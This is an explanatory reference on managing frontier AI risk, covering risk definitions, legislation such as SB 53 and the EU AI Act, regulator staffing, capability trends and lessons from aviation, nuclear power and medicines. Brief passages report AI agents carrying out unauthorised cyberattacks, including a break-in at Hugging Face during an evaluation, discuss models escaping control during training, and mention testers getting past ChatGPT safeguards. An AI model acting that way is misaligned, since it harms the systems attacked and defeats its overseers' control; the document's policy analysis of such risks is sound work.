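# Managing the Risks of Frontier AI: Can Societies Do It, and With What Institutions?

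## What managing a technology's risk involves

Risk management means working out how an activity could cause harm, estimating how likely and how bad that harm would be, and keeping the risk within a limit that someone has agreed to accept. Engineers, companies and regulators have practised it for decades in nuclear power, aviation and medicine. People began applying it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, only a few years ago, and they still disagree about the methods and who should be in charge of them.

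A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train frontier AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Two years ago, most people knew AI as a research aid and image generator, according to AP's December 2026 news report *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Today's frontier models solve long, multistep problems on their own, and some have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised.

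### Frontier AI and four catastrophic risks

"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers have set the threshold by the computing power used to train a model. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, recommended in its Advanced AI Framework that governments set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. The framework would cover a model above that threshold only if the company also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

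The computing power used to train a model is a stand-in for how dangerous the model is. It is convenient because a company can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, but Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may come to need less of it. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year for much the same reason.

A catastrophic risk is the chance of mass deaths, or of damage beyond what the responsible party could repair or pay for. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This threshold marks where legal duties begin, and it is low compared with the worst cases people have in mind. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and an engineered virus could kill many thousands of times that number. The law also exempts lawful activity of the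 federal government, which would seem to exclude lawful military use.

Three kinds of catastrophic risk recur across the laws, bills and company policies. The first is cyberattack. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* credits one of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview, with finding thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The same skill can help defenders repair flaws or attackers exploit them. The second is biological weapons, which raise a similar problem because the abilities that speed up drug discovery could also make a dangerous virus cheaper and easier to develop. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly correct.

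SB 53 covers all three, as does the July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill with a very similar definition. Meta's own policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is organised around the same three areas, with chemical weapons added to biological ones.

Anthropic's proposal includes a fourth category that SB 53 does not list, automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft called the SAFE AI Act as the first bill to address it directly. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities and to keep humans meaningfully in charge.

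Automated research could bring the other three dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare for them, though it injures nobody by itself. It is also hard to regulate without a way to measure it. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* warned that metrics for AI self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist.

### Hazard, probability, severity and risk

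A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as ice on a runway or a model that can write working malware. Probability is how likely the harm is over a stated period, and severity is how bad it would be. Risk combines the two. US aviation regulations define risk almost exactly this way (eCFR, *Safety Management Systems*, 2015), and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same definition. NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation* gives the example of a large meteor landing on your house, which would be devastating but is so improbable that the risk is low.

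Suppose that one chemical plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills 2 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 2,000. Probability times severity is 0.02 expected deaths a year for both, but they need quite different management. An industry with 500 plants of the first kind would have about five accidents a year, so it could learn from them, and the owners could probably compensate the families. An industry with 500 plants of the second kind would wait an average of 200 years for an accident, and the first one might well bankrupt the owner. Catastrophic AI risks look more like the second plant, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of their probability.

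Regulators can oversee a technology without knowing how likely accidents are, though it is harder. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission traditionally asked what could go wrong and what the consequences would be, and only later added the question of how likely it was.

A rival definition comes from ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international standard for risk management in organisations, which treats risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This includes opportunities as well as harms, and applies to a company's sales targets as much as to anyone's safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives priority to a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the broader approach, a company can deal with a risk by transferring it, for instance to an insurer.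 Ziosi and colleagues exclude that option because the transfer does not itself reduce the harm.

### Five steps, applied to one hazard

Textbooks and standards divide the work differently, but most versions contain five steps: identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them against a limit, treat the ones that are too high, and govern the whole process. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full adaptation of this process for AI companies, and borrows heavily from nuclear power and aviation. The example below uses invented probabilities, and its hazard is a model that can find and exploit flaws in software.

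Risk identification normally starts from a product's intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer also has to consider foreseeable misuse. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not do this systematically. Campos and colleagues propose that developers start with dangers already described in the literature and then run open-ended red-teaming, in which experts probe the model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. The result should be a step-by-step scenario. For example, a criminal group gains access to the model, has it find an unknown flaw in a common program, uses the flaw to build malware, and infects large companies with it. Reactor and aircraft engineers draw such scenarios as trees that run either forward from an initial fault to its consequences or backward from a disaster to its possible causes.

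Analysis estimates the scenario's likelihood and the damage it would do. Suppose criminals make 40 serious attempts a year, and without the model each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $500 million of damage. That is about a 0.4% chance of such a loss each year. If the model makes every attempt five times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to about 2%. The factor of five is the hard part to estimate. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to manage to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large listed company by ten percentage points. The developer then tests the model on those tasks. This is better than an arbitrary benchmark because the score is tied to a real-world risk, but that link rests on expert guesses about events that have rarely or never happened.

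In the evaluation step, the developer compares the result with a limit. If the limit is a 1% chance per year of a $500 million loss, a 2% chance is too high. The limit is a judgement about how much risk people should have to accept, so analysis can't determine it. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does when it allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

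Treatment reduces the risk. A developer can guard the model against theft, filter users' requests and the model's answers, and verify its customers' identities. Governments can reduce the severity of an attack, for example by replacing old software in hospitals and power grids. If these measures together leave criminals only twice as likely to succeed as they were without the model, the yearly chance falls to about 0.8%, which is within the limit.

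*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* pairs test scores with required levels of protection, so that developers know in advance which measures a given model will need. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must have level 3 security against theft to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the $500 million scale below 1%. The example is incomplete because security against theft does not stop a criminal who opens an account. A real rule would also have to specify how well the model must resist misuse by its own customers. Such numerical links are still difficult to establish, according to the paper. If a developer cannot reach the required protection, the framework requires it to pause development. That could happen often, since the paper's view is that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks.

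Governance determines who does all this and who checks it. Campos and colleagues want a named manager to own each risk, a separate senior executive to challenge that manager's decisions, and auditors and a board committee above them both. Airlines must already follow rules of this sort. The rule in the eCFR requires each airline to name an accountable executive who controls the money and the staff, and to give employees a confidential way to report dangers without fear of reprisal. The airline must also judge whether a proposed safeguard will make a risk acceptable before adopting the safeguard.

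The five steps form a cycle, which for AI has to start during training and continue after release. An aircraft's dangers mostly begin when it flies, but an AI model could escape its developer's control during training, before there is any product to inspect. It can also gain abilities after release, when someone connects it to new tools. A single round of tests just before launch would miss both.

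### What institutions have to add

Everything in the cycle is work that a company could do by itself. The cycle does not settle who makes the company do it, or what happens when the company does it badly. For that a different test is needed, and the one used from here on is this reference's own; no standard or statute contains it. An adequate set of institutions must perform seven tasks:

1. Set a limit. Someone with public authority decides how much risk is too much.
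2. Require proof. The developer has to show that its system stays within the limit, and outsiders do not have to show that it doesn't.
3. Check independently. People whom the developer cannot dismiss or keep in the dark examine that proof.
4. Learn from failure. News of accidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) reaches investigators, and their findings reach the rest of the industry.
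5. Stop what is dangerous. Someone can halt training, use or release, and the halt works.
6. Make the risk-maker pay. The cost of harm falls on the company that took the risk.
7. Reach across borders. A developer cannot escape the other six by moving, and a country can get some protection from risks that start abroad.

Doing one task well often cannot make up for neglecting another. Compensation works for the first chemical plant above. At the second, a single accident may cost more than the owner is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit deters the owner much less and the power to stop the plant matters far more.

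The institutions that carry out these tasks must act fast enough to keep up with models that change within months. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills before Congress, yet most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The institutions must also be accountable for their own conduct. An overseer can drift toward serving the industry it oversees, which political scientists call regulatory capture, or it can abuse its powers. Anthropic suggests several safeguards against abuse, including limiting the agency to acting on listed violations and possibly requiring it to go to court for its remedies. Anthropic would be one of the regulated companies and has an interest in a restrained agency, but the concern about abuse is fair.

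The test favors restraint. An authority that banned every new model could do well on most of the seven tasks, and only the requirement that it be accountable for its conduct would count against it. The test also gives no credit for vaccines, stockpiles or sturdier power grids, which would limit the damage no matter who caused it.

### Three industries for comparison

Nuclear power, aviation and medicines each sell something useful that can also kill people, and each has a much longer safety record than AI.

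The main danger to the public from nuclear power is a release of radioactive material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, and the licences contain requirements meant to keep the risk to public health at what the NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* calls an acceptably low level. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in the United Nations system, publishes safety standards and inspects nuclear material to check that countries are not diverting it to weapons.

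In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, manufacturers and airlines. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot write the rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopts common standards that its member states apply through their own law.

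The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the main regulator of medicines in the United States. A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has accepted evidence, mostly from clinical trials, that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use, and the agency can withdraw approval later. Other countries have their own regulators, and no single body approves medicines worldwide.

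## Why legislatures and regulators fall behind AI

Most of the seven tasks need a law, an agency or both, and these tend to arrive well after the technology they govern. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) gathered evidence that computing power and biological knowledge had grown exponentially for decades, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to act. One of their examples is an American air-pollution statute in which Congress tied the clean-up duties of smoggy regions to a particular ozone limit. The statute also required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that limit periodically, but did not specify what would happen to the duties when it changed.

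In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why it is hard to act early. While a technology is young it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite this "Collingridge dilemma" far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which offered ways to deal with it. He advised keeping several technical options open, and he preferred systems of many small units to a few very large ones, since a society that depends on the large ones can't easily change course. Frontier AI relies instead on a handful of developers and enormous data centres.

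The dilemma describes a tendency that regulators have often overcome. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives the example of cars. Americans had millions of them on the road before anyone cleaned up the exhaust, but regulators did catch up. The familiar cause of harm helped, because new engines still emit known gases. With nuclear power and aviation, the causes were harder to analyse, but fairly few, technically competent organisations ran the systems and could build in layers of protection. According to the article, regulators are likely to have more trouble where the cause of harm is new, or where a technology's capabilities are diffuse and hard to define.

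Regulators can easily find the few companies that train frontier AI, which helps. But the ways an AI system might escape control are new, and a general-purpose capability is about as diffuse as a capability can be. Catching up late also counts as success only if the harm done in the meantime is reversible, which was roughly true of smog but would not be true of an engineered pandemic.

### Six stages of delay

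Six things have to happen before a working rule covers a new danger: someone notices the capability, enough people agree that it is a problem, a legislature passes a law, officials write the detailed rules, an agency hires staff, and the agency enforces the rules. The European Union's AI Act is the best example for dating these steps because it is a broad law that has reached the last one for general-purpose models. Most of the timetable comes from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

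| Date | Event | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| June 2024 | The Act becomes law | 38 |
| August 2024 | It enters into force | 40 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models apply | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 80 |
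| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | 88 |

The EU's 2021 proposal for an AI law sorted systems mainly by their intended use. ChatGPT came out 19 months later and did not fit that scheme. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the EU scrambled during 2023 to make the draft cover generative models, which produce content such as text and images. Lawmakers were lucky that the draft could still be changed when the most important development in the field arrived.

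Governments can take longer to agree on a response to a problem than to notice it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software flaws, and the White House quickly began to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. A senior official spoke of an order that would let companies release models only after they had been proven safe. The order issued in June created a voluntary scheme. Two months is very fast for a government, but although officials agreed that there was a problem, they had not agreed to require anything.

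American states have legislated faster than the EU. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act, another law on frontier developers, in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while the ones that became law resemble existing industry practice. So the states moved faster partly because the laws they passed required less of developers.

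The EU fell furthest behind in the fourth stage, writing the detailed rules. The Act's high-risk category includes AI used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and the technical standards companies needed to know how to comply were late. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a postponement, proposed by the Commission in November 2025, that depended on when the standards and the bodies that check compliance would be ready. The final version moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Member states gave their final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, and the text appeared on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. At that point the Commission still had to issue guidelines for companies on risk management and quality control,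 according to a timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum (2026).

The same amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with the ban applying from December 2026. The EU can therefore amend its AI law in about eight months when governments want to, though this amendment mostly gave companies more time to comply.

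The Commission began hiring early and created its AI Office in January 2024, before the EU AI Act was law (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). But although makers of general-purpose models had duties under the Act from August 2025, the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines for another year. In July 2026, shortly before the Commission gained these powers, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An association of small European technology firms called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

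### How far AI moves during a delay

METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do unaided, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives models the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, put the doubling time closer to four months.

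If the doubling time is four months, the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay allows 4.5 doublings on this measure, or about a 23-fold increase (2^4.5). If it is seven months, the delay allows about 2.6 doublings, or roughly a six-fold increase. If the best model could complete a one-hour task on the day Congress passed the bill, the best model on the day the law took effect could complete a task of about 23 hours on the faster trend, or about 6 hours on the slower one.

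| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (the EU's gap between duties and enforcement) | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 16 months (the EU's postponement for stand-alone high-risk systems) | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| 18 months (the SAFE AI Act) | 23-fold | 6-fold |

On the faster trend, cutting the delay from 18 months to 12 would avoid nearly two-thirds of the growth. This is a reason to debate commencement dates, which usually get much less attention than the duties a law imposes.

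The calculation has serious limits. It measures task length, not risk, so the table doesn't show a 23-fold rise in the chance of catastrophe. A model might become able to complete much longer tasks and still lack the one skill an attacker needs, or it might gain that skill with hardly any change in its score. Safeguards may also improve during the delay. The tasks come mostly from software work, and success half the time is far below what most employers would accept. METR itself considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the best models of 2026 have reached that range. The trend may well have continued past that point, but METR can't confirm it with these tasks.

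### Staff, money and access

Enforcing a law takes people who can tell whether a company is complying. In the United States, the nearest thing to a frontier AI inspectorate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year. The AP puts the British counterpart's budget at about eight times that of the American centre, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. The two comparisons may use different measures, because a government loan brought the American centre's actual funding to about $15 million in fiscal 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

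The UK's AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer reports that this is more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, CAISI, which implies that CAISI has about 30 people. Soares counts 145 people at the EU's AI Office, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission wants about 40 more during 2027 if the EU budget allows.

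The table sets these beside the three older American agencies, with round figures for 2024.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | about 30 | $10 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | about 100 | about $80 million |
| EU AI Office | 145 | part of the Commission's budget |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | about 2,800 | just under $1 billion |
| Federal Aviation Administration | about 45,000 | over $20 billion |
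| Food and Drug Administration | about 19,000 | about $7 billion |

These comparisons exaggerate the gap somewhat. Most FAA employees run air traffic control or maintain its equipment, and the FDA also oversees food, medical devices and tobacco. The NRC is the fairest comparison, but it oversees more than 90 power reactors, while there are only a few frontier developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger AI oversight, says in Soares's article that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement. She wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

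Still, the budget of the American centre, CAISI, is hard to defend. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that its appropriation has stayed at $10 million for three years. That is 1% of the yearly research spending at which Anthropic's proposed framework would start to cover a company. The Institute for Progress estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year. A House bill would provide $20 million, although its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

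Pay makes the shortage worse. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty". That might work, since some people do accept lower pay. One of the British institute's team leaders turned down better-paid work in San Francisco to work there. But an agency that relies on short stays would keep losing staff to the companies it examines, and some might go easy on a company they hope to join.

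Government testers depend on AI companies' cooperation for access to their models, and more money would not change that. CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The British institute also lacks regulatory powers and depends on the same kind of cooperation. It seems to use that cooperation well. Its testers recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and told the company how. But a company that disliked such findings could stop cooperating. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

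### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that legal delay should be compared with the speed of AI adoption rather than the speed of AI progress. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Society feels the effects mainly through adoption, which happens only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption should be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, since a hospital, for example, wants evidence before it trusts a new system. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a 23-fold jump in the length of tasks that models can complete does not mean a 23-fold jump in what regulators have to deal with.

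This is persuasive for much of what the AI Act covers. An AI system that sorts job applications does harm only after employers buy it, and a regulator can watch that happen. The 16-month postponement of the high-risk duties therefore seems less alarming than it does in the table above, though people whom a biased system rejects in the meantime are still harmed.

The argument is weaker for the catastrophic risks. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so it didn't depend on any bank or hospital adopting AI first. An attacker who uses a model to find flaws in a popular browser doesn't need the browser's users to adopt AI either. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that defenders get the same tools, and that better isolation of test systems is ordinary engineering. Both may be true, but hospitals and power grids also adopt software repairs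 slowly, and that delay helps the attacker.

### Existing law, and laws that update themselves

Another reply to the pacing problem is that governments can use powers they already have. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, without a new statute. Fraud, negligence and product-safety laws also apply to AI companies, although courts are slow. Existing law can work quickly, but it is not well suited to the problem. Export controls restrict which foreigners may have a technology, and they were a poor tool for establishing whether a model was safe for anyone to use. Transformer reports that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the June decision.

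Legislatures can also plan for change when they write laws. Marchant and colleagues list methods including expiry dates, compulsory reviews, faster rule-making, and broad principles in place of detailed instructions. California, for example, reviews its definitions every year. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as risky even if it falls below the usual computing threshold, and a separate code of practice sets out how developers can meet their duties.

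Delegation has had mixed results in Europe. The code gave developers guidance within about a year of the Act's passage, and most of the leading ones signed at least part of it, though Meta refused. For the high-risk duties, delegating to standards bodies only moved the delay to a later stage. The ozone statute had the same flaw on a smaller scale, since updating one part of a law achieves little if another part assumes that nothing will change. Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider a law, but a deadlocked legislature could let a useful safeguard lapse without replacing it.

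For frontier AI, the most promising combination is probably a short statute that sets firm duties and an agency that can revise the technical thresholds. This approach still faces the staffing problem, because it depends on the agency having people who understand the technology.

### Congress after the November 2026 elections

The midterm elections are the strongest recent evidence that politics can catch up. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily with more than half of voters. More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions. The poll and the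 caucus show concern well beyond specialists, and both came within four months of the Hugging Face break-in.

Agreement on the problem may not produce a law. In early December, AP found no consensus on what a bill should contain or whether it should override state laws. There is also a dispute about who should write it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January 2027, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues relay reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

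The Democrats will also need at least four Republican senators, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and if every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Some Republicans have backed proposals to slow AI down, so a deal is possible. If the new Congress got a bill signed by July 2027, with the same 18-month delay as the SAFE AI Act, its main duties would begin by January 2029, the month Trump's term ends.

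## How nuclear power, aviation and medicines became safer

Nuclear power, aviation and medicines are the best evidence on whether societies can manage a dangerous technology. Airliners and medicines became much safer over the twentieth century, and reactors probably did too. These improvements took decades, and Congress usually acted only after people had died.

### Disasters and the reforms that followed

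By 1937 a bill to replace America's weak drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history. That year a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections, under the name Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. Its laboratory checked how the mixture looked, tasted and smelled, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, but no law required a test for toxicity. Less than six gallons killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the rest only because the word "elixir" on the label implied that the mixture contained alcohol, and it did not.

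Roosevelt signed the stalled bill in June 1938, and from then on a manufacturer had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, before selling it. The next big change followed thalidomide, a sedative that harmed more than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. In October 1962 Congress required proof of effectiveness as well as safety. When the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products it had allowed since 1938, it found about a thousand ineffective.

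According to the FAA, aviation leaders lobbied for the first federal air safety law, passed in 1926, because they thought air travel could not reach its commercial potential without one. Thirty years later, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, and the government had done little about the risk of collisions. Reformers had wanted new legislation since the early 1950s, according to *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*, but Congress at first created only a board to modernise the airways. Two more collisions followed in the spring of 1958, both between civil and military aircraft. The FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* recounts that President Eisenhower then asked for quick legislation. He signed the law creating the FAA that August.

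One major reform in nuclear power came without a disaster. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted reactors and regulated their safety since 1954, and critics thought the two jobs conflicted. In 1974, Congress split the commission and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Five years later, there was still an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. No deaths from radiation are known. The NRC then required better training, clearer control rooms and serious emergency plans, and the plant operators founded an institute, INPO, to inspect one another's plants.

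The disasters of 1937 and 1956 gave Congress a reason to pass reforms that people had already been working on for years. The same happened in 1962, after Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959. AI bills are therefore worth drafting even if they cannot pass yet. But Congress can also respond to a crisis by passing a bill that doesn't address it very well. The 1962 law required proof that drugs were effective, but thalidomide worked as a sedative, so this requirement would not have kept it off the market.

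### How much safer they became

Commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate there would be over 7,000 a year today, according to an LSE review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, with 394 deaths on board. The two counts may define an accident differently, but the improvement is clearly very large. The fatal accident rate has also kept falling, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

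Some regions have benefited much more than others. Over the past five years, African airlines had 9.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 0.18 for North Asian airlines. This is partly because African airlines fly more turboprops, whose accident rate worldwide is nearly four times that of jets. But the gap is still wide for jets alone, at 5.37 against 0.14, even though airlines buy jets from the same few manufacturers. Maintenance, airports, training and oversight must therefore matter a great deal too.

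Medicines have no equivalent of the crash rate, because a drug's harm can be hard to tell apart from the illness it treats. As a rough comparison, the United States has had no diethylene glycol poisoning on the scale of 1937's, whereas the World Health Organization linked syrups contaminated with it or a similar chemical to more than 300 deaths in three countries in 2022, mostly of small children. American regulation has been worse at catching subtler harms. Doctors prescribed the painkiller Vioxx for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

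The evidence that reactors have become safer is thin because there are so few of them. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) cites one estimate of about one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and another of between one per 1,300 and one per 3,600. American power reactors have run for roughly 4,700 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a meltdown. If the true rate were one per 3,000, the chance of no meltdowns over that period would be about 21% (e^(−4,700/3,000) ≈ 0.21). At one per 1,300, it would be about 3%. American reactors have probably become safer, but the absence of meltdowns can't prove it.

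### Why airliners are so reliable

John Downer, who studies technology and its regulation at the University of Bristol, asks how anyone can know that an airliner is safe before it has carried passengers. The FAA expects a safety-critical system to average more than a billion hours between failures. Testing one system for that long would take over 114,000 years.

Engineers estimate how reliable an aircraft is by testing its parts and calculating the reliability of the whole. Suppose an aircraft has two identical parts and needs only one of them, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But failures often have a common cause, as when a flock of birds flies into both engines. Tests can also miss flaws. Pressure tests on the Comet, an early jet airliner, did not reveal that its rectangular windows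 caused cracks at the corners, and engineers found out only after two of the aircraft had crashed.

Airliners turn out to be about as reliable as the FAA predicts, even though by this reasoning a prediction of one failure in a billion hours should be worthless. Downer argues that the predictions really rest on experience with earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs slowly. Air forces used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before manufacturers put either into an airliner. Since a new model closely resembles older ones, their record is a good guide to how it will perform. The industry also studies its crashes in great detail, and the lessons apply to the next model because it has much the same parts.

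Concorde was the exception, with an almost entirely new design and twice the speed of other airliners. The fleet made only about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a crash. People remember Concorde as safe because it never had another, but Downer concludes that it was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. That is a lot to conclude from a single crash, since an aircraft that crashed once per million flights would still have about a 5% chance of crashing within its first 50,000. But Concorde's record doesn't support the idea that a radically new design can be as reliable as a familiar one.

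Downer thinks reactors have more in common with Concorde than with ordinary airliners. The world had only about 400 reactors in 2011, built to many designs and adapted to each site. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts elsewhere stressed how different their own plants were from the ones that failed. If they are right, years of safe operation at one plant are also weak evidence that another is safe. In his book *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that the methods behind aviation's success transfer to other technologies much less easily than people believe.

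Downer's argument is convincing about machinery, but machinery causes only a minority of crashes. The argument doesn't explain the safety gap between African and North Asian airlines, or the collisions that better air traffic control has prevented. It also depends on manufacturers' restraint in changing designs, which regulators can't fully enforce. In a later article, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer points out that a regulator can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but can't perfectly define what counts as a light modification. An AI regulator would face the same problem every time a developer updated a model.

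### Six conditions, and how frontier AI compares

Downer's work and the three histories suggest six conditions that help a society make a technology safer. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs change slowly | Yes | Partly, but plants differ | Only after approval | No |
| Many small failures to learn from | Yes | Some | Yes, but often hard to detect | Yes, but few resemble a catastrophe |
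| Settled science | Mostly | Mostly | Often not | No |
| Identifiable operators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for open weights |
| One company's accident hurts the whole industry | Yes | Very much so | Somewhat | Unclear |
| Public pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Growing |

Only aviation comes close to meeting all six. Medicines are the most encouraging comparison for AI. Every new drug is a new substance, and doctors often don't fully understand how it works, but trials make up for this by measuring what happens to patients. This works largely because the pill on sale is the same as the one in the trial, whereas an AI model's abilities can grow after it is tested.

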